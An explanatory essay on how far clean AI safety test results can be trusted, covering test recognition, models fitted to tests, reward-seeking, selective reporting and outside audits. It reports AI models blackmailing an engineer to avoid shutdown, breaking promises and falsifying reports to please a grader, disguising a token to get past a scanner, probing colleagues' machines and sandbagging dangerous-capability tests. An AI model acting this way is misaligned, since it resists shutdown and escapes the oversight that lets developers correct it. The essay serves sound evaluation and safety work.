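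To find out whether awareness of being tested changed a model's behaviour, a developer can suppress the internal signal of that awareness and rerun the test. But if the behaviour changes, the suppression may have affected more than awareness. A sensible control is to check whether random internal changes of the same size have the same effect. Nayan and colleagues did this with small models and found that they did not. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* adds that treating awareness as a single quantity to suppress ignores whether the model classifies the test as one of ability or of safety.

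Outside auditors usually cannot see a model's internal activity, so they rely on matched cases and changes to the prompt. For this reason, Vishwarupe and colleagues treat behaviour as the main evidence and use signs that the model recognised the test, whether stated or internal, to help explain it. A company with full access can combine the methods. A difference between matched cases is easier to attribute to the model reacting to being tested if the difference shrinks when the signs of a test disappear.

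### Hazardous agents that pass by recognising the test

After the invented agent passed four tests, the probability that it is hazardous was 2.7%. That figure assumes that no hazardous agent recognises the tests. The company checked its tests on an agent known to be hazardous. If that agent did not change its behaviour when tested, its failures don't show how often the tests would catch an agent that does.

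Suppose 30% of hazardous agents recognise all four tests and behave well throughout. The battery misses all of these and 11% of the rest:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.11 = 38%

The probability of the hazard after a pass is then 8.6%, more than three times the earlier figure. The table shows how this probability varies with the share of hazardous agents that recognise the tests.

| Hazardous agents that recognise the tests and behave well | Hazardous agents that pass the battery | Probability of the hazard after a pass |
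| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 38% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 56% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 20% |

If hazardous agents instead became more reckless in tests, the battery would catch more of them and 2.7% would overestimate the probability, which would still be at least 2.4% because of the network-drive problem. Safe agents might also become more careless in tests, and then the company would reject some agents that would have behaved well at work.

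If the 30% is right, a fifth test of the old kind has only a 0.1% chance of exposing the hazard. The network-drive test has only a 1.0% chance, because an agent that recognises the other tests will probably recognise this one too. Suppose the company can build a test that no agent can distinguish from real work, and that otherwise detects hazardous agents as well as one of the original tests does. That test has a 4.2% chance of exposing the hazard, so the company should run it next. A pass would lower the probability of the hazard from 8.6% to 4.6%. But if the agent recognises the new test after all, a pass lowers the probability only to 8.5%, the same as another pass on an old test would.

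## Checking whether the system was fitted to the tests

Even a test that no system can distinguish from real work can lose value if the developer used it to build the system. A system is fitted to a set of tests when their contents or results influenced how the developer built it. This is harmless if the developer responded to each failure by removing the hazard, but if the developer only stopped the system from failing those tests, a system that still has the hazard is very likely to pass.

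Suppose fitting has raised a hazardous agent's chance of passing the invented company's battery to 90%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.9, and a pass lowers the probability of the hazard from 20% to only 18%. The record of 520 clean trials would look the same if the agent's makers had never seen the battery.

### Cars reinforced on one side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars, introduced its small overlap test in 2012. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with 25% of its width, as when a front corner strikes a tree. IIHS ran the test on the driver's side, because a car always has a driver but not always a passenger. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles after the test began, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned the top rating,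 "good".

IIHS later took seven small SUVs with a good driver-side rating and crashed them on the passenger side. The table gives the ratings they would have earned. Intrusion is how far the car's structure pushed into the cabin.

| Small SUV | Passenger-side rating | What the structure showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar on both sides |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical on both sides, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
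| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion on the passenger side |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked symmetrical, but had much more intrusion on the passenger side |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked symmetrical, but had much more intrusion on the passenger side |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly asymmetrical, with 10 inches more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off |
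| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly asymmetrical, with 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, attribute the different ratings mainly to greater intrusion on the passenger side. The manufacturers of the Forester and the CX-5 had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material only on the driver's side, a difference an engineer cannot see. Visual inspection is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether manufacturers fitted a design to a test.

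Some of the difference has other causes. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side of any car, and the gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V are small enough to be normal variation between crashes. But IIHS also ran an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Many models face that older test on both sides, because in some countries the driver sits on the right. The RAV4 did well on both sides in the older test but poorly on the passenger side in the small overlap test, which only IIHS ran and which manufacturers had faced only on the driver's side.

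The driver-side ratings were still accurate for drivers. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with that side if doing so let them improve more vehicles quickly. A buyer would be wrong only to treat the rating as evidence about the passenger.

IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017. In one later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The Ford Escape rated poor. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reported that Ford had reinforced the Escape's driver's side for the 2017 model year but not its passenger side.

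### Training away the failures

AI developers can fit a model to a test by training it on examples that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic did this. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down.

The researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The average rate of misconduct across three tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included more reasoning about ethics, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training data it reached about 1%. But training on similar scenarios did not reduce misconduct on automated audits kept separate from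 the training. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

They then tried training data that looked quite unlike the tests. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This produced the same improvement on the tests with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment assessment. The two models' test scores were nearly the same, so only the separate assessment showed that one had improved more generally.

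Released models show a similar difference. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this evaluation. Of the released models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

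Training on the test is sometimes the right fix. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. If the hazard is only that the jailbreak works, it is gone once the model resists that jailbreak. But blackmail in a fictional office was a sign of a broader problem, so stopping the blackmail left most of that problem in place.

A high score during training is a poor guide to success elsewhere for the same reason. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares three runs that retrained models for safety with a guardrail (a safety measure in the model's context) in place. It reports that the run with the highest average training reward, 0.855 against 0.793 and 0.784, improved least on separate test prompts without the guardrail. That run also used a different training method and 1,000 prompts instead of 30, so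 the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### Test material in the training data

A model can also be fitted to the tests unintentionally, through contamination of its training data. Developers train models on huge collections of text, which may include published test prompts, transcripts of earlier models taking the tests, and papers that explain which answer is correct. A model can learn the right responses to those prompts, or learn that such scenarios are tests, without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

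Suppose a hazardous agent has learned the safe response to 400 of the company's 520 trials but has a 1% chance of deleting data in each of the rest. Only those 120 trials can reveal the hazard. The agent has a 30% chance of passing them all, compared with 0.5% if all 520 were new to it and independent. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of the hazard to 7% instead of 0.13%.

Kutasov and colleagues could rule out contamination in their own experiments because the models they used had finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. Developers of later models cannot use this argument for those scenarios, because their training data may include copies or discussions of them.

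### Releasing the version that passes

A developer may run the same tests on many versions of a model, adjust the training after each run and release the first version that passes. The released model will then have passed whether or not it is safe. It might be safe, it might have learned to behave well only in the tested situations, or it might behave well because it recognises a test. The published results could look the same in all three cases.

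The strength of this argument depends on how the developer obtains each new version. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example. Suppose 90% of the models a developer trains are misaligned, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains each model to pass, and a small adjustment is enough to hide misalignment from the test, then a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and starts again with another randomly chosen training method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

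The example illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Passing is good evidence of alignment among models that nobody has adjusted to pass. Training a model to pass can break the connection between passing and alignment, but drawing new models at random and keeping one that passes does not.

However, a commenter on the post objected that training methods are likely to succeed or fail together. The invented company shows how much this matters. If no agent recognises the tests, a hazardous agent passes the battery 11% of the time. If each version also has an independent 20% chance of being hazardous, the first version to pass has a 2.7% chance of being hazardous, however many failed before it.

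Now suppose all versions come from the same training data, so either all of them have the hazard or none do. Each hazardous version deletes files in a slightly different way and has its own 11% chance of passing. The company keeps making versions until one passes or it reaches some limit. If one passes, the company announces the pass without mentioning the failures.

| Most versions the company will try | Chance that a hazardous version passes | Probability of the hazard after the announcement |
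| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 30% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 69% | 15% |
| 20 | 90% | 18% |

With 20 attempts, selection alone produces the 90% figure, even if nobody trains on the test items. The company itself should not believe the 18%, because in this example a safe version never fails. One failed version would therefore show that they all have the hazard.

Real developers rarely follow such a mechanical rule. They also use attackers who change their methods as the model changes, which makes it harder for the model to learn a fixed set of answers. But a developer who keeps changing the model until the attackers find nothing has still fitted it to those attackers.

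### Tests built from real incidents

Working on failed tests can sometimes remove a hazard, though the procedure does not guarantee safety. OpenAI found that its long-running model behaved more safely in production after it improved on tests built from its earlier incidents. This is better evidence than a higher test score because the improvement appeared in real use.

The tests themselves may also have helped. They reflected long, realistic work, and one of the repairs, training the model to remember instructions, addressed a general cause and kept the model aligned for longer. Remembering instructions is useful in many situations that no test covers.

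OpenAI published no figures for the improvement. The new monitor could also pause a session, so the weeks without serious circumvention do not show what the model would have done without it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Replaying known incidents is a reasonable way to check a repair, but it provides less evidence about new kinds of incidents.

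The OpenAI and Anthropic results are compatible. Training on a test is more likely to remove a hazard if it addresses the cause of the failures and the model cannot pass just by learning a response to particular scenes. To tell whether training removed the hazard or only taught the model to handle those scenes, a tester needs situations in which these would lead to different behavior. For example, an agent that has learned to check who owns a file before deleting it should also take care with databases and virtual machines, but one that has learned only to leave alone the kinds of folders that appeared in the tests will not.

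### A model that tries to satisfy its grader

Testing a system in new situations does not always show whether it was fitted to the tests. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, even in new situations.

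Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, separate them by changing what a model believes about the grader:

1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Train the other on documents that reverse the two preferences.
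3. Give both copies a task in which they have to choose between honesty and finishing.
4. Compare their behaviour. The more closely it follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

The documents give each party's preferences but no examples of a model acting on them, so the copies cannot simply imitate one. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might treat them as false or detect the test.

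The researchers used checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
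| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. If a developer had tested the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint would have looked more honest than the early one, even though its honesty depended far more on its belief about the grader.

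The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, although the trend was weaker on some tasks. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed much less, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

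Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one choice of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Models trained to please a known party also mostly gave the expected result, but the one trained to please users sometimes still favoured the grader.

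The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. It does not show how often released models, which go through safety training, seek reward. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model could just mean that the documents didn't change its beliefs.

Even so, the paper notes that new test items can fail to expose a reward-seeking model. A model that has memorised test items will probably fail on new ones, but a reward-seeker can pass them, including ones its developer has never seen, if it correctly guesses what the grader will reward. Training it against misconduct may only teach it more about what graders reward.

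### Asking for the history of the battery

An assessor should ask how often the developer ran the battery, which versions failed and what changed after each run. Keeping a log of this takes little effort if the developer starts before the first run, but reconstructing one afterwards may be impossible.

Whether the system was fitted to the tests can greatly change the result. Suppose the company's log shows that an earlier version of the agent deleted data outside its task, so that version was certainly hazardous, and that the company then retrained it. If such repairs remove the hazard half the time, the retrained agent has a 50% chance of having the hazard before it takes the battery again. If an agent with the hazard now has a 90% chance of passing, a pass lowers the probability that it has the hazard only to 47%, more than twice the 20% for an agent that nobody has tested.

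Assessors need to know what changed between runs as well as how many there were, because twenty runs on models trained from scratch by different methods are much less worrying than twenty runs on one model with small repairs in between. Some of the fitting will also be missing from the log if the developer leaves out informal runs, or if engineers who have read the tests design the system to pass them without ever running them. An outside assessor usually has to trust the log.

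### Tests that the developer has not seen

A separate team or an outside body can write tests and withhold them from the developer. If the company's repaired agent passed a set of withheld tests that a hazardous agent passes only 11% of the time, the probability of the hazard would fall from 50% to 10%.

A developer who keeps a test out of training gives up information that could improve the system. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on misalignment detectors, points out that the choice of what to leave out affects both how well the developer can measure alignment and how much retraining will cost. In the earlier example, only 18% of models pass the test, so a developer who discards every failure would have to train five or six models on average to get one that passes, which could be unaffordable for a large model.

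If the developer repairs the failed model instead, the withheld test begins to guide the design. The testers can slow this down by reporting only a pass or a fail, but then the developer doesn't know what to repair. A compromise is to describe the kind of failure, keep the items secret and use a fresh set next time.

Testers can also withhold the grader from training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained some agents with judgements from GPT-5 mini and evaluated them with another model, Qwen 3 32B, and did the reverse for other agents. The evaluation used 72 tasks kept out of training. An agent that had only learned the quirks of one grader would have done worse with the other. This check fails if both graders miss the same hazard, as they would if neither inspected the network drive.

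Withheld tests also fail as a check for fitting if they use the same templates as the public tests, or if test material leaks. Secrecy may not help at all against a reward-seeking system.

### Comparing old items with new ones

If a system does better on old items than on new ones of equal difficulty, it was probably fitted to the old ones. The passenger-side crash test came close to an ideal comparison because it mirrored the original driver-side test.

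For most tests, equal difficulty is hard to establish. The company could write 520 new trials and run both sets on an older agent that it built before the original battery existed. If the older agent fails equally often on both, the sets are about equally difficult for it. Comparing failure rates takes thousands of trials when failures are rare, so an agent that fails often is more useful. Writing, checking and grading the new trials could cost as much as the first battery.

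The company's current agent had no failures on the old trials. If fitting the agent to those trials hid a tendency to delete data in 1% of situations, 520 independent new trials would have a 99.5% chance of revealing it. If the new trials differ from the old ones only in their file names, the agent may pass them by applying what it learned from the old ones.

A system can fail new tests without having been fitted to the old ones. Anthropic reports that, after progress on its blackmail tests, it searched a wider range of simulated settings and found four kinds of harmful behaviour, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, in models from several developers. The new scenarios differed from the old ones in subject and probably in difficulty, so the failures show that the old tests were incomplete, but not that developers had fitted their models to those tests.

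### Retiring used items

Once developers have designed for a test for long enough, nearly everything passes it. When IIHS introduced its side-impact test in 2003, about one in five models earned a good rating. Years later, all 20 small SUVs in one group earned a good rating on that test, but their ratings varied widely on a tougher version, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*.

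Designing cars to do well on the old test had still been worthwhile. A 2011 study of ten years of crash data linked a good side rating to a 70% lower risk for the driver. Building a safer car may be the easiest way to pass a test that resembles the real danger closely enough.

Replacing a test costs money and means that new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Running the old and new versions on the same systems for a while preserves some comparability. Developers can also keep retired test items to check that an old fault has not returned, since failing one is still evidence of the hazard.

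Retiring old tests doesn't stop developers from fitting a system to their replacements if those are predictable. If the company publishes its 520 trials after each release and writes the next set from the same 20 templates, developers can train the system on those templates before the new trials exist.

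## Deciding what to say and do after a pass

A company that took the invented agent's 520 clean trials at face value would estimate a 0.13% probability that the agent is hazardous. If the grader ignores the network drive and 30% of hazardous agents recognise the tests, the better estimate is 8.6%. A company that acted on the lower figure would be falsely reassured, meaning more confident or less cautious than the pass warrants.

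Losing caution after a pass is a separate problem from misjudging the probability. Suppose the staff keep hourly backups that would recover 90% of anything the agent wrongly deleted. Before testing, the probability of the hazard was 20%, so the expected loss was 20% × 10%, or 2%, of what a hazardous agent would destroy without backups. If the staff stop making backups after the pass, the expected loss rises to 8.6%, more than four times what it was before the tests, even though the agent is now less likely to be hazardous. Stopping the backups would have reduced the expected loss only if the pass had lowered the probability of the hazard below 2%.

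Correcting the estimate does not guarantee that people stay careful. A manager could know the figure is 8.6% and still cancel the backups because "it passed".

### False reassurance in medicine

Doctors have worried for decades about patients who relax after a clean result. In *False-negative results in screening programmes*, Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000) looked for evidence of what happens when screening misses a disease. From 6,660 abstracts they found 420 potentially relevant studies, but most were about test accuracy, and only eight had information about the consequences of a miss. They concluded that even good programmes miss cases and that a miss may delay the detection of breast and cervical cancer. They found little evidence about the psychological effects.

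Behavioural harm is clearer in people who went to a doctor with symptoms and received an all-clear. Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle (2015), in *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'*, reviewed 19 studies of how such patients responded to later symptoms that might mean cancer. Some patients delayed seeking help because the earlier all-clear led them to assume the new symptoms were harmless too. Others delayed because they had felt dismissed and did not want to seem like hypochondriacs. The effect could last for months or years. Fourteen of the 19 studies were qualitative, so they can show how an all-clear leads to delay but not how often it does.

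In November 2020, Liverpool began offering rapid covid tests to people without symptoms. In *Performance of the Innova SARS-CoV-2 antigen rapid lateral flow test in the Liverpool asymptomatic testing pilot*, García-Fiñana, Hughes and colleagues (2021) compared the rapid test with a laboratory test in 5,504 people. The rapid test detected 28 of the 70 infections that the laboratory test found, a sensitivity of 40%. A negative result lowered the probability of infection only from 1.3% to 0.8%. Nearly everyone who tested negative was uninfected, but mainly because few people in the group had the virus.

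Liverpool's covid-19 testing programme could have done more harm than good if negative results had made people much more reckless. Zhang, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions*, found no sign that it did. During the first weeks of intensive testing, admissions were 43% lower (95% interval 29% to 57%) than the researchers expected from similar areas without the programme. This is a net effect, so the admissions figures can't show whether some people took more risks after a negative result while others isolated after a positive one.

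A truthful all-clear has some benefit, though perhaps less than one would expect. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) combined 14 randomised trials with 3,828 patients. Testing did not measurably reduce patients' worry about illness, but it slightly reduced later visits to the doctor once the reviewers excluded outlying trials. The equivalent benefit for the company is that its staff can stop checking every deletion by hand. This is a good reason to tell them about the pass, along with what it does not establish.

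### Wording the conclusion

The next table covers the four kinds of claim that people base on a pass. For each kind, it gives one sentence that the invented agent's results support and one that overstates them. For the comparison, suppose the previous version went through the same trials and deleted data outside its task in 12 of them.

| Claim | Supported | Overstated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent cannot do it | "The agent deleted nothing outside its task in 520 trials. Each of our tests catches about 60% of agents in which we planted this fault." | "The agent cannot delete data outside its task." |
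| It does it less often than some rate | "If the trials were independent and the grader missed nothing, the failure rate in jobs like these is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence." | "The agent will make fewer than six wrong deletions in every 1,000 jobs." |
| It is safer than its predecessor | "On the same 520 trials, the old version deleted data outside its task in 12 and the new version in none." | "The new version has solved the deletion problem." |
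| It is safe enough with safeguards | "The agent passed. With access to one folder and backups that we have tested separately, we accept the remaining risk for tidying jobs." | "The agent is safe." |

Besides a clean battery, the supported sentence in the last row needs tested backups and someone with the authority to accept the risk.

A true statement can also mislead. Kaur considers a laboratory that runs the 520 AdvBench prompts to look for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. "No harmful outputs were observed" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean the model is safe. Kaur wants the laboratory to say instead that the rate is below one in 174, which makes it obvious that the test was too small for a harm that rare.

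Adjectives such as "serious" need the same care. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had not observed "any serious circumvention of safeguards" in the several weeks since it restored access to its long-running model. The claim is modest because it describes what OpenAI saw and for how long, but a reader would also need to know how many sessions there were and what counts as serious. In its replay test, OpenAI classed as low-severity a case in which the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines. It gave the same rating to a case in which the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. A reader who considers either case serious would draw a different conclusion from the same record.

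### What a reader needs to see

Kaur's template for reporting a clean result has 22 fields, but most readers can judge a pass from far fewer. The table below fills in the most useful ones for the invented agent. It also lists how often the developer ran the battery and when the result expires, which the template lacks.

| Item | Entry for the invented agent |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | Deleting data outside the task |
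| Trials and failures | 520 short jobs built from 20 templates; no failures |
| 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 0.57% if the trials are independent; 1.8% if results from the same template have a correlation of 0.2 |
| Result on systems known to be hazardous | Each test catches 60%; estimated from 20 runs, so the true figure could be 36% to 81% |
| Result on systems known to be safe | All pass |
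| Likelihood ratio of the pass | 0.38, assuming that 30% of hazardous agents recognise the tests |
| Conditions not tested | Full-day jobs, access to the whole server, Japanese file names |
| Times the battery was run | Once, on this version only |
| Claim | No failures in short jobs in one folder; no claim about other work |
| Expiry | The next change of model, tools, permissions or users |

The larger upper bound is three times the smaller, and a reader could not calculate it from the number of trials alone. The 1.8% figure comes from the beta-binomial model because Kaur warns against using the effective sample size in the formula for the bound.

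Developers seldom publish these entries, although only the results on known systems require an expensive new measurement. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on one another.

Kaur also recommends that before running the tests, developers publish which harms they will test for, what failure rates they want to be able to detect and how the results will determine their decision. Otherwise, a developer that set out to rule out a 0.1% failure rate could see no failures in 520 trials and then claim that its target had always been 1%.

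### When a pass stops applying

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They propose that every finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds.

A new version of the model is the most obvious reason for a pass to lapse. Suppose each update has a 5% chance of introducing the hazard into an agent that lacked it, and never removes it. The company's 8.6% rises to 13% after one update and to 22% after three, above the 20% it started with. Rerunning the old battery after each update takes little effort and will catch some of these changes, but it will miss the same kinds of cases as before.

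A pass may no longer apply once the agent has new tools or permissions, even if the model stays the same. During the tests, the agent could change files in a single folder. If the company then connects it to a cloud console, the test results are still evidence about its work in single folders, but they provide no direct evidence about how it handles virtual machines. New users have a similar effect. A second department may write vaguer instructions or organize its files differently, and the company then has to check again whether its tests resemble the work.

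A new kind of incident differs from these because the system has not changed. When OpenAI's long-running model disguised a token to get past a scanner, the company learned that its tests had left out a type of failure, but the model was no more hazardous than it had been the day before. After such an incident, the pass should no longer count, even if the incident happened at another company with a similar system, because it raises the probability of a hazard that the tests could not detect.

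Brundage and colleagues recommend combining regular deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents. A date alone is a poor way to decide when a pass expires, because an agent may stay as safe as it was for a year if nobody changes it, but needs another review as soon as it gets a new tool.

A lapsed pass is still evidence, so the company can keep the 520 results in its calculation for jobs that the change did not affect. But it should stop quoting the old conclusion until someone has worked out what the results still support.

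### Adding other kinds of evidence

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI described three ways in which it measures alignment: fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial auditing.

The fixed tests cover only risks that OpenAI already knows about. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, they check, for example, whether an agent goes beyond its permissions, misleads the user or hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing. Because the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can use them to compare generations of models, notice when one gets worse and check whether a repair worked. But they cover only chosen environments, and a model may recognise the tests.

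Observation provides evidence about the work that people actually give a model, including problems that no test writer thought of. This is how OpenAI learned about the faults in its long-running model. OpenAI also counts its simulations based on past conversations as observation. But observation reveals only failures that have already happened and that someone noticed, so it is a bad way to learn about very harmful ones.

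In adversarial auditing, AI agents search for misconduct that fixed tests and ordinary use would not reveal. A successful search shows that a failure is possible, but RBC-Ukraine reports that it does not show how often the failure occurs in real use. The outcome also depends on the auditors' access and resources, so an audit that finds nothing may mean only that the auditors had too little time.

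OpenAI concludes that the three together give more convincing evidence than any one of them. This is right when each can find hazards that the others miss. Suppose the invented company uses its agent on real work. The agent goes through 300 situations where it could delete the wrong files, and a hazardous agent would do so in 1% of them. If the staff would notice every wrong deletion and find none, the probability of the hazard falls from 8.6% to 0.5%. If they would notice only half of the deletions and still find none, it falls to 2.1%. Another pass on an old test would leave it at about 8.5%. Real work gives better evidence because an agent that behaves well only in tests has no reason to behave well during real work, and the owners of files on the network drive will probably notice if their files disappear.

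A hazardous agent would delete the wrong files in about three of 300 situations, so the company should keep its backups.

### Several claims behind one conclusion

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers threats from misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research on AI, and chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

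A conclusion like this rests on different kinds of claims, as in Anthropic's earlier *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 lacked consistent dangerous goals and that it could not carry out complex sabotage without being caught. Anthropic did not think these two claims were enough, so it also examined the main routes by which the model could do harm and the obstacles to each.

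How much doubt such an argument can tolerate depends on how its claims combine. Suppose it makes three claims: the model has no dangerous goals, it could not pursue such goals, and the safeguards work. Each has an independent 10% chance of being false. If the conclusion needs all three claims, the argument has a 27% chance of failing. If any one of them is enough to prevent a catastrophe, the argument fails only when all three are false, which has a 0.1% chance.

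The second structure is much stronger, but only if the claims fail independently. Suppose each claim still has a 10% chance of being false, but there is a 5% chance of some circumstance that makes all three false at once. The chance that all three are false is then about 5%, fifty times the 0.1% it would be if they failed independently.

Anthropic warns that a model could recognise its tests and deliberately do badly on those for dangerous abilities. Such a model might appear to have good intentions and little dangerous ability, and the claims about its goals and ability would then be false for the same reason. The claim about safeguards would also be less reliable if Anthropic had designed them for the weaker model it thought it had.

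Safeguards can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors over the next eleven months, so they gave no protection there, however well they had done in tests. This lapse had nothing to do with evaluation awareness, so it would not by itself have made the claims about the model's goals or abilities false. But a claim that a model is "safe enough with safeguards" needs evidence about where the safeguards are switched on, as well as how well they work.

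An assessor can test an argument of this kind by assuming that one claim is false and asking how likely the others would then be. For example, the assessor could ask whether the company would still trust test results showing the model was incapable if the model had a dangerous goal. If not, the two claims should not count as separate protection.

### Independent assessments inside OpenAI

Outsiders can seldom carry out that exercise, because the evidence is inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will examine some of it: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessments also support OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

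Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for subversion, in which a model undermines the measures that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they will assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The evidence for the third claim depends largely on the fourth, because if nobody could detect such reasoning, a record without any known attempts would be weak evidence that there were none.

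METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can sample saved versions of the model and read records from the run, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this work is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two agree on the scope. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some findings.

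Transluce will assess the alignment tests themselves, on terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

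The restrictions on publishing matter as much as the access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. If Transluce found a serious gap that affected only an internal model, the public report would look the same as if there were no gap, so the lack of such findings is not evidence either way. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

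Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which helps readers distinguish questions Apollo answered from those it could not examine.

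Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has too much control over who the assessors are, whom they speak to and what they see. It notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed in September to "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and considers the four organisations credible, but agrees that the assessments fall short of the commitment. He adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

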